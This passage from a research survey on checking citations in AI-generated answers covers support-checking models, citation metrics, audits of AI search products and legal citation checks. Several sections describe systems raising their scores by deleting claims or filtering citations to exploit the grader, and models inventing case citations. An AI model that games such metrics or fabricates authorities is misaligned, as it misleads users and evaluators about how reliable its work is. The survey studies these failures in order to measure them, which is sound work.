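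DeBERTa rejected three quarters of the claims that human annotators considered supported. Goo and colleagues conclude that much of strict verifiers' higher rejection rate comes from false rejections. This is likely when most citations are good, because even a modest error rate on the good ones produces many flags. Suppose 30 of 1,000 citations do not support their claims, and a strict verifier catches all 30 but also rejects 15% of the other 970. It would flag about 175 citations, nearly 18% of the total, and more than four in five of those flags would be wrong.

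The share of flags that were wrong is unknown because nobody labelled the new answers by hand. The SciFact error rates can't be used to estimate it, because the citations in the new answers must have been easier to judge. DeBERTa rejected three quarters of the supported claims on SciFact, and at that rate it would have flagged most of the new citations, but it flagged fewer than a fifth. AttrScore flagged the smallest share, but that share isn't necessarily the true one, since AttrScore missed many unsupported claims on SciFact.

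Goo and colleagues then compared the citations that three of the verifiers flagged in a sample of 300. Agreement between pairs of verifiers was high on which citations were supported, at 0.90 to 0.96, but only 0.27 to 0.30 on which to flag. Agreement on flags is twice the number of citations that both verifiers flagged, divided by the total number of flags from the two.

The reported percentages imply that AttrScore flagged 13 citations, GPT-4o 20 and DeBERTa 53. DeBERTa flagged about four times as many citations as AttrScore, so their agreement would have been only 0.39 even if DeBERTa had flagged all 13 that AttrScore did. AttrScore and GPT-4o flagged similar numbers of citations, but only five were the same. The estimate of agreement for that pair is rough because they flagged so few citations, and its 95% interval runs from 0.08 to 0.50.

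A stricter threshold is therefore only part of the explanation. AttrScore, GPT-4o and DeBERTa were about equally good at scoring supported claims above unsupported ones on SciFact, and differed mainly in their thresholds. Adjusting the threshold can make two verifiers flag the same number of citations, but they may still flag different ones. Goo and colleagues propose using human labels to set the threshold so that the verifier catches a chosen share of unsupported citations.

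Rates from different studies therefore can't be compared unless the studies used the same verifier with the same settings. Goo and colleagues warn that cutting each passage to a fixed length before showing it to the verifier, which saves money, raises the apparent unsupported rate severalfold. Zhao and colleagues' figures for Canadian case law likewise depend on their verifier as well as on the systems they tested. Goo and colleagues used only scientific texts, so the gap between verifiers could be larger or smaller for legal and financial texts.

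### Current support-checking models

Most comparisons of specialised models use LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that *MiniCheck* introduced. The benchmark's test set contains 29,320 claims from eleven datasets, including summaries of news articles and meetings, Wikipedia sentences, and answers from chatbots and search engines. The usual score is balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity. Random guessing would get 50%. The following scores come from *HalluGuard* (2025), *ThinknCheck* (Rao, Han and Callison-Burch, 2026) and *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026).

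| System | Parameters | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 8 billion | 76.5% |
| MiniCheck-7B | 7 billion | 77.4% |
| ThinknCheck | 1 billion | 78.1% |
| Jev 1.13.0 | Not stated | 78.7% |
| Clef | 27 billion | 79.0% |
| ThinknCheck-Science | 1 billion | 79.2% |
| Nimble-v4-max | 27 billion | 79.5% |
| GauntletScore | Three models combined | 79.5% |

The first two scores date from 2025 or earlier and the rest from 2026, and the best score rose by about two points between the two groups. Hobbs and Hinson, whose company sells GauntletScore, calculate a 95% interval of 78.5% to 80.5% for their result, a range that includes several rival scores. The two ThinknCheck models were also trained on the benchmark's development examples, which may give them an advantage on its test set.

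Errors in the human labels make small differences between verifiers' scores even less reliable. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks, including the 11 datasets in LLM-AggreFact, and found that 9.1% were ambiguous and 6.7% had the wrong label. One ambiguous case depended on knowing that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United, and others on whether a rounded number counts as a match. When Seo and colleagues corrected the labels and removed the ambiguous examples, MiniCheck-7B fell from second to fifth among nine verifiers.

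Balanced accuracy also doesn't show which kind of mistake a verifier makes. Do Rosario and Atef compared Jev with GPT-6 Astra on 495 claims from the benchmark's development set and found balanced accuracies of 73.3% and 73.8%. But Jev accepted 46 of the 198 unsupported claims, while GPT-6 Astra accepted 28. That difference matters far more than the half-point gap in balanced accuracy to a law firm that wants to stop bad citations before filing.

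Even after training, a model can still accept a claim because it shares words with the passage. Rao and colleagues trained ThinknCheck to write a short explanation before its verdict, and accuracy fell to 57.5% when they trained a version without the explanation. They also tried rewarding the model for correct verdicts in the right format, but this made it less accurate, and it often accepted claims because they reused phrases from the document. ThinknCheck was also close to chance on claims that required arithmetic.

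None of the eleven datasets in LLM-AggreFact is devoted to law or finance. The closest is probably ExpertQA, which uses questions written by specialists. The six leading published systems score only 59% to 61% on it, compared with 87% to 91% on RAGTruth, which tests answers from RAG systems. A high average on LLM-AggreFact is therefore weak evidence that a verifier can check a legal brief or an analyst's report. A firm choosing a verifier should test it on claims that its own lawyers or analysts have labelled.

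## Measuring citation use and unsupported claims

A verifier gives one verdict at a time, and a long answer may need dozens. Comparing systems, or deciding whether an answer is good enough to use, requires summarizing those verdicts in a few numbers. Metrics differ in what they count, so the same answer can have an "unsupported" rate of 12.5% under one and 40% under another.

### Two tables

Most of the metrics can be computed from only two tables, which *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used to audit commercial AI search products. The first table records which passages each claim cites. The second records which passages support each claim, whether or not the answer cites them. Filling the second takes much more work because the verifier has to compare every claim with every passage. *DeepTRACE* required about 80,000 verdicts.

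Suppose an analyst asks how a company's business changed in 2023. The system retrieves eight passages from the company's filings, and its answer makes ten claims. This table combines the two kinds of record.

| Claim | Passage cited | Passage that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | 4 | None (4 supports part of it) |
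| 8 | 5 | None |
| 9 | None | 6 |
| 10 | None | None |

Claim 7 is "Revenue rose 25% to $100 million in 2023", but passage 4 contains the revenue without a growth rate or earlier figure. Claim 8 is that new shops caused the growth, but passage 5 only describes the company's offices. Claim 9 is that debt fell. Passage 6 contains the figures, but the answer doesn't cite it. Claim 10 is a forecast of further growth, which none of the eight passages supports.

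In the formulas below, $A_{ij}$ is 1 if claim $i$ cites passage $j$, and $B_{ij}$ is 1 if passage $j$ fully supports claim $i$. Each is 0 otherwise. There are $n$ claims and $m$ passages.

### Precision and recall

Citation precision, which DeepTRACE calls citation accuracy, is the share of citations whose passage supports the claim.

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}B_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}}=\frac{6}{8}=75\%$$

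Citation recall counts claims instead of citations.

$$\text{recall}=\frac{\text{claims supported by the passages cited for them}}{n}=\frac{6}{10}=60\%$$

An uncited claim lowers recall but, as Thakur and colleagues point out, leaves precision unchanged. An answer with fifty claims, and one good citation supporting one of them, therefore has a precision of 100% and a recall of 2%. Researchers often combine the two in an F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is about 0.04 here.

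The standard automatic versions come from *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the ALCE benchmark. ALCE treats each sentence as a claim and uses 100-word passages. To measure recall, it joins all the passages cited for a sentence and uses the entailment model TRUE to test whether the combined text supports the sentence.

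ALCE's precision rule is more complicated. Let $\phi$ be 1 if TRUE finds that some text supports sentence $s_i$, and let $C_i$ be the set of passages cited for it. A citation $c_{ij}$ is irrelevant if its passage can't support the sentence alone and the other passages don't need it:

$$\phi(c_{ij},s_i)=0\quad\text{and}\quad\phi(C_i\setminus\{c_{ij}\},s_i)=1$$

A citation counts as correct if it is relevant and the cited passages together support the sentence. TRUE's results matched human annotators' judgments of the same answers 85% of the time for recall and 78% for precision.

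Joining the passages matters when a claim depends on more than one document, such as a filing deadline that follows from a rule and an order. ALCE would count both citations as correct, because together they support the deadline. DeepTRACE's second table records support from each source separately, so both citations would count as wrong and the deadline as unsupported. Anyone applying that method to legal answers should add a column for the combined passages.

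ALCE's test can also reject useful citations when sources are duplicated, as Qian, Fan and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models*. Suppose the answer cites the rule and two copies of the order. Removing either copy leaves the other, so ALCE marks both as irrelevant, even though the deadline has no support without at least one of them. Under a relaxed definition that accepts both, GPT-3.5's precision rose from 52% to 68% on one of ALCE's datasets and from 25% to 47% on another.

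Qian and colleagues also relaxed recall, which is riskier. Their version leaves out any sentence that has no citation and no support in the retrieved passages. They wanted to avoid penalizing common knowledge and transitional sentences, which need no source, but the rule also leaves out invented claims that have no citation. In the example, it would exclude claim 10, a baseless forecast, and recall would rise from 60% to 67%.

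A stricter method comes from Yuan and Wang (2026), in *L-MARS*, a study of a system that answers legal questions. Each claim gets one label: supported ($S$), partially supported ($P$), unsupported ($U$), citation unreachable ($X$) or no citation. With $T$ as the total number of claims, the formulas are:

$$\text{strict precision}=\frac{S}{S+P+U+X}\qquad\text{strict recall}=\frac{S}{T}$$

In the example, $S$ is 6, $P$ and $U$ are 1 each, and $X$ is 0, so the scores are again 75% and 60%. If the citation for claim 8 were a dead link, strict precision would stay at 75%, whereas a metric that skipped unreachable sources would give 6 out of 7, or 86%. Under that metric, a system could raise its score by inventing web addresses.

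Thakur and colleagues were more generous, giving half credit for partial support. TREC, a series of search evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, kept that rule in 2025, according to *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026). With half credit for claim 7, precision would be 81% and recall 65%.

### Citation utilisation and source necessity

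Citation utilisation is the share of retrieved or listed sources that the answer cites.

$$\text{utilisation}=\frac{\text{passages cited at least once}}{m}=\frac{5}{8}=62.5\%$$

DeepTRACE's "uncited sources" metric should be the remaining 37.5%, but its published formula divides the number of cited sources by the number listed, which gives the cited share. The paper's worked example has no uncited sources and a score of 0 out of 5, and its scorecard treats anything under 5% as acceptable, so the intended metric is clearly the uncited share. The formula as printed would give the worst possible score to an answer that cited every source it listed.

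Source necessity is the smallest number of sources needed to support every supported claim, divided by the number listed. In the example, the necessary passages are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6, so necessity is also 62.5%. The match with utilisation is a coincidence, because passage 5 is cited but supports nothing, and passage 6 is necessary but uncited.

If passage 1 also supported claim 3, passage 2 would be redundant and necessity would fall to 50%. DeepTRACE might still count both passages as necessary, because it computes a minimum vertex cover rather than the smallest sufficient set of sources.

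High utilisation is not desirable when some of the retrieved passages are irrelevant. If passages 5, 7 and 8 are irrelevant to the question, the ideal answer cites the other five and scores 62.5%. Reaching 100% would require adding three useless citations. Utilisation also depends on how many passages the system retrieves. The same answer would score 25% if the system had retrieved twenty. A low score is still worth investigating, because an uncited passage might contain an exception that the answer omits.

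Evaluation kits for RAG use the similar name "context utilisation" for several other measures. *RAGBench* (Friel, Belyi and Sanyal, 2024), a dataset that includes legal contracts and financial reports, defines utilisation as the share of the retrieved text, by length, that the answer draws on, and completeness as the share of the relevant text that the answer draws on. Suppose a system retrieves 1,000 words, of which 400 are relevant, and the answer draws on 500 of the retrieved words, of which 100 are relevant. Utilisation is 50% and completeness is 25%.

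*RAGChecker* (Ru, Qiu et al., 2024) identifies which claims in a reference answer the retrieved passages support, then calculates what share of them also appear in the system's answer. This version ignores irrelevant passages, so it is more useful to a lawyer or analyst than a count of cited sources. However, someone has to write a complete and correct reference answer to every test question.

In the Ragas toolkit, context precision measures whether the retriever ranked useful passages first. Ragas' *Context Precision* gives the example of a question about where the Eiffel Tower is, with two retrieved passages. One places the Eiffel Tower in Paris, and the other places the Brandenburg Gate in Berlin. The score is 1.0 when the Paris passage comes first and 0.5 when it comes second, although the answer is the same.

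None of these measures shows whether a passage influenced the answer. *SCORE* (2026) tries to measure this influence by removing one claim at a time from the retrieved material and recording how much a model's confidence in the answer falls.

### Four unsupported rates for one answer

The ten-claim answer has at least four defensible unsupported rates.

| What counts as unsupported | Count | Rate |
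|---|---|---|
| Citations whose passage gives no support at all | 1 of 8 | 12.5% |
| Citations whose passage doesn't give full support | 2 of 8 | 25% |
| Claims that no retrieved passage fully supports | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| Claims that no cited passage fully supports | 4 of 10 | 40% |

The first two rates differ because claim 7 passes if partial support is enough. The last two differ because the system retrieved evidence for claim 9 but didn't cite it. Searching the company's complete filings might lower the rate further, since the forecast in claim 10 could come from a letter to shareholders that the system never retrieved.

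The unsupported-statement rate, as DeepTRACE defines it, is the third of these, except that it leaves out sentences that don't address the question:

$$\text{unsupported-statement rate}=\frac{\text{relevant claims with no supporting source}}{\text{relevant claims}}$$

RAGChecker's faithfulness score is the share of all claims that the retrieved passages support, which is 70% in the example. These rates help a developer find invented material. The 40% rate is closer to what a reader experiences when they check the citations and find adequate evidence for only six of the ten claims.

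All four rates also depend on the verifier, as Goo and colleagues showed, so a published rate means little unless readers know which verifier was used, how partial support was counted and which passages were searched.

### Raising the score by deleting claims

The quickest way to improve the analyst's answer on these metrics is to delete claims 7 to 10. Each of the six remaining claims has one citation, and all six citations are good, so precision and recall both rise to 100%, F1 rises from 0.67 to 1, and all four unsupported rates fall to zero. Only utilisation gets worse, falling to 50%, because claim 8 was the only one that cited passage 5.

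But the analyst has lost the revenue figure, which passage 4 contained, and the claim that debt fell, which needed only a citation. A more careful editor would have removed the growth rate from claim 7, added a citation to claim 9, and deleted only claims 8 and 10. That answer would keep eight claims and also score 100% on precision and recall, so neither metric would show that it was better.

In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, Chaganti (2026) had a small model write cited briefs on 63 research questions and tested the effect of deleting claims that failed a check. Deleting them raised faithfulness, defined as the share of cited claims that their sources support, from 44% to 69%. But the briefs then cited 27% of the sources they should have, down from 39%.

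Chaganti therefore multiplies the two into a single score called trustworthy coverage:

$$\text{trustworthy coverage}=\text{faithfulness}\times\text{citation recall}$$

By this measure, deletion barely helped, raising the score from 0.168 to 0.184. "Citation recall" has a different meaning here from ALCE's. It is the share of a reference list of sources that the brief cites, and Chaganti splits it into two factors:

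$$\text{citation recall}=\text{retrieval recall}\times\text{utilisation}$$

Retrieval recall is the share of the listed sources that the system found, and utilisation is the share of the sources it found that it also cited. In Chaganti's main experiment, the system found 43% of the listed sources and cited over 90% of those. Despite this high utilisation, the briefs missed about 60% of the listed sources.

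Multiplying by recall doesn't fully solve the deletion problem, because recall counts sources rather than claims. Suppose a complete answer to the analyst would cite six passages from the filings, and this one cites three of them. Its trustworthy coverage is 75% faithfulness times 50% recall, or 37.5%. Deleting the four claims raises faithfulness to 100% without removing any of the three sources, so the score rises to 50%.

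A better safeguard is to list the points a complete answer should make and count how many the evaluated answer makes with adequate support. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026) describes an evaluation of this kind, in which assessors listed expected facts and a report got credit for a fact only if the citations supported the sentence containing it. Suppose the analyst's question calls for twelve points, and claims 1 to 6 each make one of them. Supported coverage is 50% both before and after the deletion. Combining it with citation precision gives an F1 score of 0.60 before and 0.67 after, which is much more realistic than a perfect score.

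Coverage has the opposite weakness, since a system can raise it by writing more. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (2026) reports that longer answers tended to get higher coverage in an evaluation scored entirely by an LLM, with no length penalty. The longer answers came from differently designed systems, so length may not have been the cause. Reporting precision alongside coverage would reveal padding with poorly supported claims, but not with well-supported trivia.

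Gao and colleagues anticipated some of these tricks. They tried copying the top retrieved passage as the whole answer and citing it, and then copying only its first two sentences. Both got nearly perfect citation scores. But on ALCE's separate measures, the full passage scored low on fluency because it was unnaturally long, and the two sentences scored low on correctness because they left out too much.

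Choosing answers by their automatic score also inflates that score. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic citation recall. On one dataset, automatic recall rose by 8.6 percentage points, but human-judged recall rose by only 4.6. On another, the gains were 10.2 and 8.9 points, so the inflation was much smaller.

*Insider Knowledge* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in a test of how far a system could exploit knowledge of the grading method. Filtering the system's citations raised its automatic support score from 0.83 to 0.99. As in the VeriCite experiment, the filter and the automatic scorer relied on similar judgements. In another TREC evaluation, human judges gave versions of the system scores between 0.59 and 0.80. The two evaluations used different tasks, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the 0.99 doesn't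 indicate how much support a human reader would find.

### DeepTRACE's audit of public systems

DeepTRACE's metrics are based on a user study. In *Search Engines in an AI Era*, Venkit, Laban and colleagues (2024) watched 21 people with technical expertise use an AI search product and Google, and identified 16 common weaknesses in the AI products. The team turned these into eight metrics, including the citation and source measures above and measures of overconfidence and one-sided answers.

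The 2025 audit applied the metrics to nine systems: three AI search engines, GPT-5 with web search, and five products that do longer research before answering. It used 303 questions, of which 168 were on debated topics, such as whether alternative energy can replace fossil fuels, and 135 came from the participants' own fields. Scripts collected 2,727 answers from the systems' websites, and an LLM judged which sources supported which sentences. These are the results for six of the systems as of 27 August 2025, with utilisation calculated from the share of sources left uncited.

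| System | Sources listed | Utilisation | Relevant sentences unsupported | Citation accuracy | Source necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 18.3 | 100.0% | 12.5% | 79.1% | 87.5% |
| YouChat deep research | 57.2 | 33.7% | 74.6% | 72.3% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5 web search | 13.5 | 48.3% | 58.9% | 31.4% | 32.8% |
| Perplexity deep research | 7.7 | 42.5% | 97.5% | 58.0% | 5.5% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 3.6 | 67.4% | 90.2% | 62.1% | 31.2% |
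| Gemini deep research | 33.2 | 85.5% | 53.6% | 50.3% | 33.1% |

Gemini cited most of the sources it listed, but more than half of its relevant sentences had no support in any of them. YouChat listed 57 sources on average and left about two thirds uncited. The three AI search engines had a smaller share of unsupported relevant sentences than most of these systems (23% to 47%), but their citation accuracy was only 40% to 68%.

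The verdicts behind these figures are rough. Two annotators repeated 100 of the support judgements, and the correlation between the LLM's verdicts and the human labels was 0.62, where 1 is perfect. If the LLM and the annotators gave only yes-or-no verdicts and each found support in half the cases, this correlation would mean they agreed about 81% of the time. The LLM's prompt also allowed a verdict of partial support, but the table reports only yes or no, and the paper doesn't explain how partial verdicts were converted.

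Unreadable sources added another error. The software couldn't read about 15% of the web pages, often because of paywalls, and Venkit and colleagues left those pages out of the support calculations. A sentence whose only evidence was behind a paywall would therefore count as unsupported. This would seriously distort results in law, where much of the commentary and many research databases require a subscription.

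Some of the results are also hard to reconcile. Perplexity's average answer had about 30 sentences and six citations, of which three or four were accurate. Yet only 2.5% of its relevant sentences had support in any source, or roughly one supported sentence in every six answers. Combining averages this way is imprecise, but the gap is very large. It may exist because many accurate citations belonged to sentences that the LLM had marked as irrelevant, which the unsupported rate ignores.

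The paper also has smaller oddities. Gemini's citation accuracy is 50.3% in the table but 40.3% in the text. GPT-5 deep research scored exactly 87.5% on three metrics and 12.5% on a fourth, which would be a strange coincidence across 303 questions. The audit is good evidence that popular products left many claims without adequate support in 2025, but it isn't reliable enough to rank those products.

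*Cited but Not Verified* (2026) audited 14 models and found that their links usually worked and led to relevant pages. Factual accuracy was the weakest of the three measures for every provider, and it fell when the models searched more. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites results from DRACO, a benchmark of 100 tasks drawn from real use of Perplexity, on which the best system scored 65% for citation quality.

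Scores for finished reports don't show where errors began. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traced errors to their source in three open-source research systems, in which several AI agents pass information to one another. In the two systems with stronger models, the lower-level agents' main error was inventing material, while the coordinating agent mainly made citation errors. The third system, which used a smaller model, invented material at every stage.

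## Checking legal citations

A passage from a court decision can support a claim word for word and still be the wrong authority for it. A higher court may have overruled the decision, or it may come from a jurisdiction whose law doesn't govern the dispute. Checking a legal citation therefore requires more than the usual metrics, which depend on whether the passage supports the claim.

### Four questions about an authority

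A full check asks four questions, in this order:

1. Existence: is there a decision or statute at the place cited?
2. Fidelity: does the answer describe it correctly, including its conditions and exceptions?
3. Applicability: does it support the particular proposition for which the answer cites it?
4. Currency: is it still good law in the relevant jurisdiction?

The order matters because a checker has to find the opinion before comparing a description with it, and has to know what the court held before deciding whether the opinion helps an argument.

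*Planned Parenthood v. Casey* is a real 1992 decision of the US Supreme Court, but a citation to it can still fail each of the later tests. The Court reviewed several Pennsylvania restrictions on abortion and held that a state could not place an "undue burden" on abortion before the fetus was viable. It upheld most of the restrictions but struck down a rule that a married woman had to notify her husband.

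| Test failed | Claim that cites *Casey* | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | The Court struck down Pennsylvania's restrictions on abortion. | It upheld most of them. |
| Applicability | A private hospital may not refuse to perform abortions. | *Casey* limited what states could do, not private hospitals. |
| Currency | A state may not place an undue burden on abortion before viability. | This describes *Casey* accurately, but the Supreme Court overruled it in 2022, in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*. |

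Whether a case is current authority depends on the place and the date. A Sixth Circuit ruling on federal law binds federal trial judges in Kentucky but not those in New York. *Casey* is still the right citation for how courts judged abortion laws in 2019, although the Supreme Court overruled it in 2022.

The first three tests require a database lookup, a reading of the opinion and legal judgement, as the claims about *Washington* did. To check currency, American lawyers use a citator, a service that lists the later decisions citing a case and marks those that overruled or criticised it. The two best-known citators, Shepard's and KeyCite, are part of LexisNexis and Westlaw, which charge for access.

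### The Stanford audit of 2024 products

A commercial product has made the currency error shown in the table. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) found that Lexis+ AI, a research assistant from LexisNexis, answered a question by applying the undue burden standard from *Casey*. The correct standard after *Dobbs* is rational basis review, which is much easier for a state to satisfy.

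The Stanford-led audit also covered two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, and included OpenAI's GPT-4 for comparison. In February 2024, a Thomson Reuters executive had said that retrieval in the Westlaw product "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero".

Magesh and colleagues wrote more than 200 legal queries and preregistered them, recording the test before running it so that they couldn't adjust it to suit the results. They reviewed the answers by hand. They classified an answer as a hallucination if it contained incorrect information or falsely asserted that a source supported a proposition, and as incomplete if it was a refusal, didn't address the question, or stated correct facts without a citation.

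Lexis+ AI did best, with 65% of its answers accurate. Westlaw's tool was accurate on 42% and hallucinated on about 33%, nearly twice the rate of about 17% for each of the other two legal products. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the queries, so at most about 23% of its answers were accurate. Its hallucination rate was low partly because it seldom gave a full answer. All three products hallucinated less than GPT-4.

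Magesh and colleagues chose the queries to expose weaknesses, so these rates don't show how often a lawyer would have met an error in ordinary work. Some queries contained a false premise, such as that Justice Ginsburg had not joined the Supreme Court's decision legalising same-sex marriage. Ask Practical Law AI accepted that premise and added more false information. The results are also for products from 2024, which the vendors have had more than two years to change. LegalCiteTrust, a 2026 benchmark from China, tests newer commercial products, but under a different legal system.

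### Finding out whether the authority exists

A model's memory is a poor source of case citations. In *LegalCiteBench*, Chen, Yin and Zhou (2026) turned 1,000 American court opinions into research questions and asked 21 models to list the authorities that each court had cited, without giving them any documents. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 6.8 on a scale from 0 to 100 that combined precision and recall.

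The task is harsher than real research, because a model got no credit for a suitable case that the court hadn't cited. But for 20 of the 21 models, more than 94% of low-scoring answers on this and two similar tasks named a specific citation or case rather than abstaining. When Chen and colleagues told the models to abstain if unsure, the models fabricated less, but their citations were correct no more often.

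The models scored much higher, between 40 and 96, when they judged a citation or case they were given. Those scores are hard to trust as a measure of legal knowledge, because on one of the tasks, checking whether a case was the right authority, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 91 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70.

Looking the citation up in a database is safer, provided the database is nearly complete. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (Ovcharov, 2026) shows how misleading an incomplete database can be. Four commercial models answered 100 questions about Ukrainian law. A program then checked each statute article they cited against a citation graph, which links court decisions to the articles they cite. The program counted an article as real if at least one decision in the graph cited it.

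Building such a graph is fairly quick. Ovcharov's companion paper, *Automatic Construction of a Legal Citation Graph* (2026), describes a pattern-matching program that processed 100.7 million Ukrainian decisions in about five hours. But the first graph used for the test held only about 467,000 citation records, and 15% to 21% of the models' citations were missing from it. Ten weeks later, a rebuilt graph held 331 million records, and the missing share for the same answers fell to between 0.1% and 1.1%.

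The reason is that a small sample of decisions leaves out articles that courts seldom cite. If the graph contains a fraction $p$ of all citation records, and courts have cited an article $k$ times, the chance that the article appears is roughly

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

In a graph built from one record in a thousand, an article that courts have cited 5,000 times has a 99% chance of appearing, and one cited ten times has a 1% chance. The smaller graph therefore measured how often courts had cited an article. Ovcharov originally published that graph's result as a hallucination rate, which looked plausible partly because it was close to the 17% to 33% in the Stanford audit.

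Ovcharov then compared rejected citations with a separate register of legislation. The smaller graph had rejected 54 citations from a fifth system, and all 54 were real articles. The larger graph rejected four of 1,108 distinct citations, and at least two of those did not exist, including article 393 of a Housing Code that ends at article 193. A failed lookup is therefore useful evidence against a citation when the graph has good coverage. Lookups did not help rank the models, because nearly every citation passed.

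### LePhantomCite and the limits of free databases

American case law has a similar coverage problem. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, extracted 27,949 distinct citations from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers commonly used LLMs. About 10% were missing from CourtListener, a free database run by a nonprofit. Most of the missing citations used Westlaw's or Lexis's own numbering.

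Citations from newer models still need to be checked. The Princeton team gave 92 drafting prompts to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, and checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25% of citations from the early GPT-3.5 models were invented or had the wrong case name. The rate fell to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, but rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. These percentages are much lower than the Stanford ones partly because the Princeton team counted individual citations instead of whole answers, and didn't count it as an error when an answer misdescribed a real case.

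To test whether AI could catch such errors, Liu and colleagues built LePhantomCite, a set of 1,300 short texts. A thousand are excerpts from the old briefs, half of which the team altered. The other 300 are descriptions of court holdings that LLMs wrote for an earlier study, and the team checked these against Westlaw. The set has five kinds of errors: a citation to no real case, a real citation with another case's name, a wrong page number, a misquotation, and a false account of what the court held.

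The checking models worked as agents, searching legal databases and the web for up to 30 steps. Each kept a list of every citation, quotation and holding in the excerpt and marked each item as correct, hallucinated or pending. Claude Code, a commercial agent from Anthropic, used its own system for managing the search. In this table, precision is the share of flags that were right, and recall is the share of errors found.

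| Checker | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without search | 36.9% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5 with search | 40.8% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 16.9% | 66.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B with search | 28.9% | 65.0% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 76.1% | 62.8% |

GPT-5 with search found the most errors but raised about three false alarms for every two correct flags. About a quarter of the citations in LePhantomCite contain an error. A careful lawyer's brief would have a smaller share of errors, so more of GPT-5's flags would be false alarms. If errors were ten times rarer and correct citations were no easier to check, GPT-5 would raise about fifteen false alarms for each correct flag. Claude Code would waste much less of a lawyer's time, but it missed more than a third of the errors.

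Some of the false alarms came from gaps in CourtListener. The test included 132 correct citations that a CourtListener lookup didn't return. Gemini flagged 65.9% of them as hallucinated, apparently treating absence from the database as proof. GPT-5 flagged 25.0% and confirmed 40 of the 132 through other sources.

Gaps in free data also help explain the errors that GPT-5 missed. It caught 95.2% of the misquotations and 83.2% of the misrepresented holdings, but only 52.8% of the wrong page numbers. The official page numbers of many opinions are available only on Westlaw and Lexis. Across all agents, about a fifth of the retrieved opinions had no usable text or no page numbers.

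American court opinions belong to the public, but reading them can be expensive. The federal courts' system charges by the page, and commercial services can charge up to $100 for a query. People without lawyers, who are especially likely to rely on a chatbot, are therefore among the least able to check its answers. Canada has a free national database, CanLII, with nearly complete coverage of decisions since 2001. But Liu, Stammbach and Henderson point out in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* that CanLII doesn't allow automated agents to use it.

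Real briefs may be harder to check than these excerpts. The team made its fake citations by naming law reports that don't exist, such as a fourth series of the *California Reporter*, whereas a chatbot often invents a plausible page in a real series. The excerpts had a median of two citations each, while the longest brief the team collected had more than 1,000. Even with so few citations, GPT-5 reached its 30-step limit on 29.5% of the excerpts.

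The agents were still useful on unaltered text. They found more than ten mistakes in the original briefs that the lawyers had missed, including a citation to volume 216 of a law report that should have been to volume 276.

### Quotations with and without the statute

Models are far more likely to produce genuine quotations from the law when they are given its text. In *GRACE*, Xu, Huo and colleagues (2026) asked two small models 195 questions about Canadian federal legislation, both with and without the relevant act in the prompt. One was the ordinary Qwen3-4B model, and the other was a version the team had trained on similar questions with answers that quoted the law.

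| Model | Act supplied | Quotations | Traceable to the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Yes | 57 | 78.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | No | 184 | 3.3% |
| Trained version | Yes | 344 | 80.2% |
| Trained version | No | 273 | 16.8% |

When given the text of the act, the trained version quoted six times as often as the ordinary model, but each quotation was hardly more likely to be genuine. The ordinary model quoted three times as often without the text as with it, and only about six of the 184 quotations it gave without the text could be traced. Its quotation marks would therefore have misled a reader who took them as a sign of care.

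Even with the act supplied, about a fifth of both models' quotations failed the check, which was fairly generous. It accepted fragments joined together if each appeared word for word in the act. This makes sense for statutes, where one rule often consists of an opening phrase and a lettered paragraph some lines below, but it carries the same risk as the ellipsis in the tenancy example.

An unbroken quotation can also omit an exception in a separate subsection. One GRACE question concerns an embassy that bought a house for its diplomats. Section 4(1) of the Canadian act bars non-Canadians from buying residential property, but section 4(4) exempts foreign states that buy for diplomatic purposes. An answer that quoted section 4(1) exactly but told the embassy it had broken the law would pass any quotation check.

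Removing the quotation marks defeats such a check completely, as the lawyer in *Leiske v. Kidd* showed. Brinsa reports that the lawyer had used Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool, to help draft the brief. The day after filing his correction, he told the court that the cited authorities "are real" and "support the arguments advanced". Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026) gave a counterexample in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*. The corrected brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for the idea that fiduciaries, people with a legal duty to act for a company, almost always have financial interests aligned with it. *Perconti* is a real decision, but it concerns the use of corporate funds for personal benefit and doesn't contain that idea.

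A checker that relied on database lookups and text searches would have approved the citation. The judge, Will, ordered the lawyer to explain why he had kept the flawed propositions and to say whether he had read the opinions before filing the correction. Will (2025) had noted the same problem in an earlier case, *Daniel Jaiyong An v. Archblock, Inc*, where some authorities in a motion did not support the propositions they were cited for.

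### Fidelity and applicability in long reports

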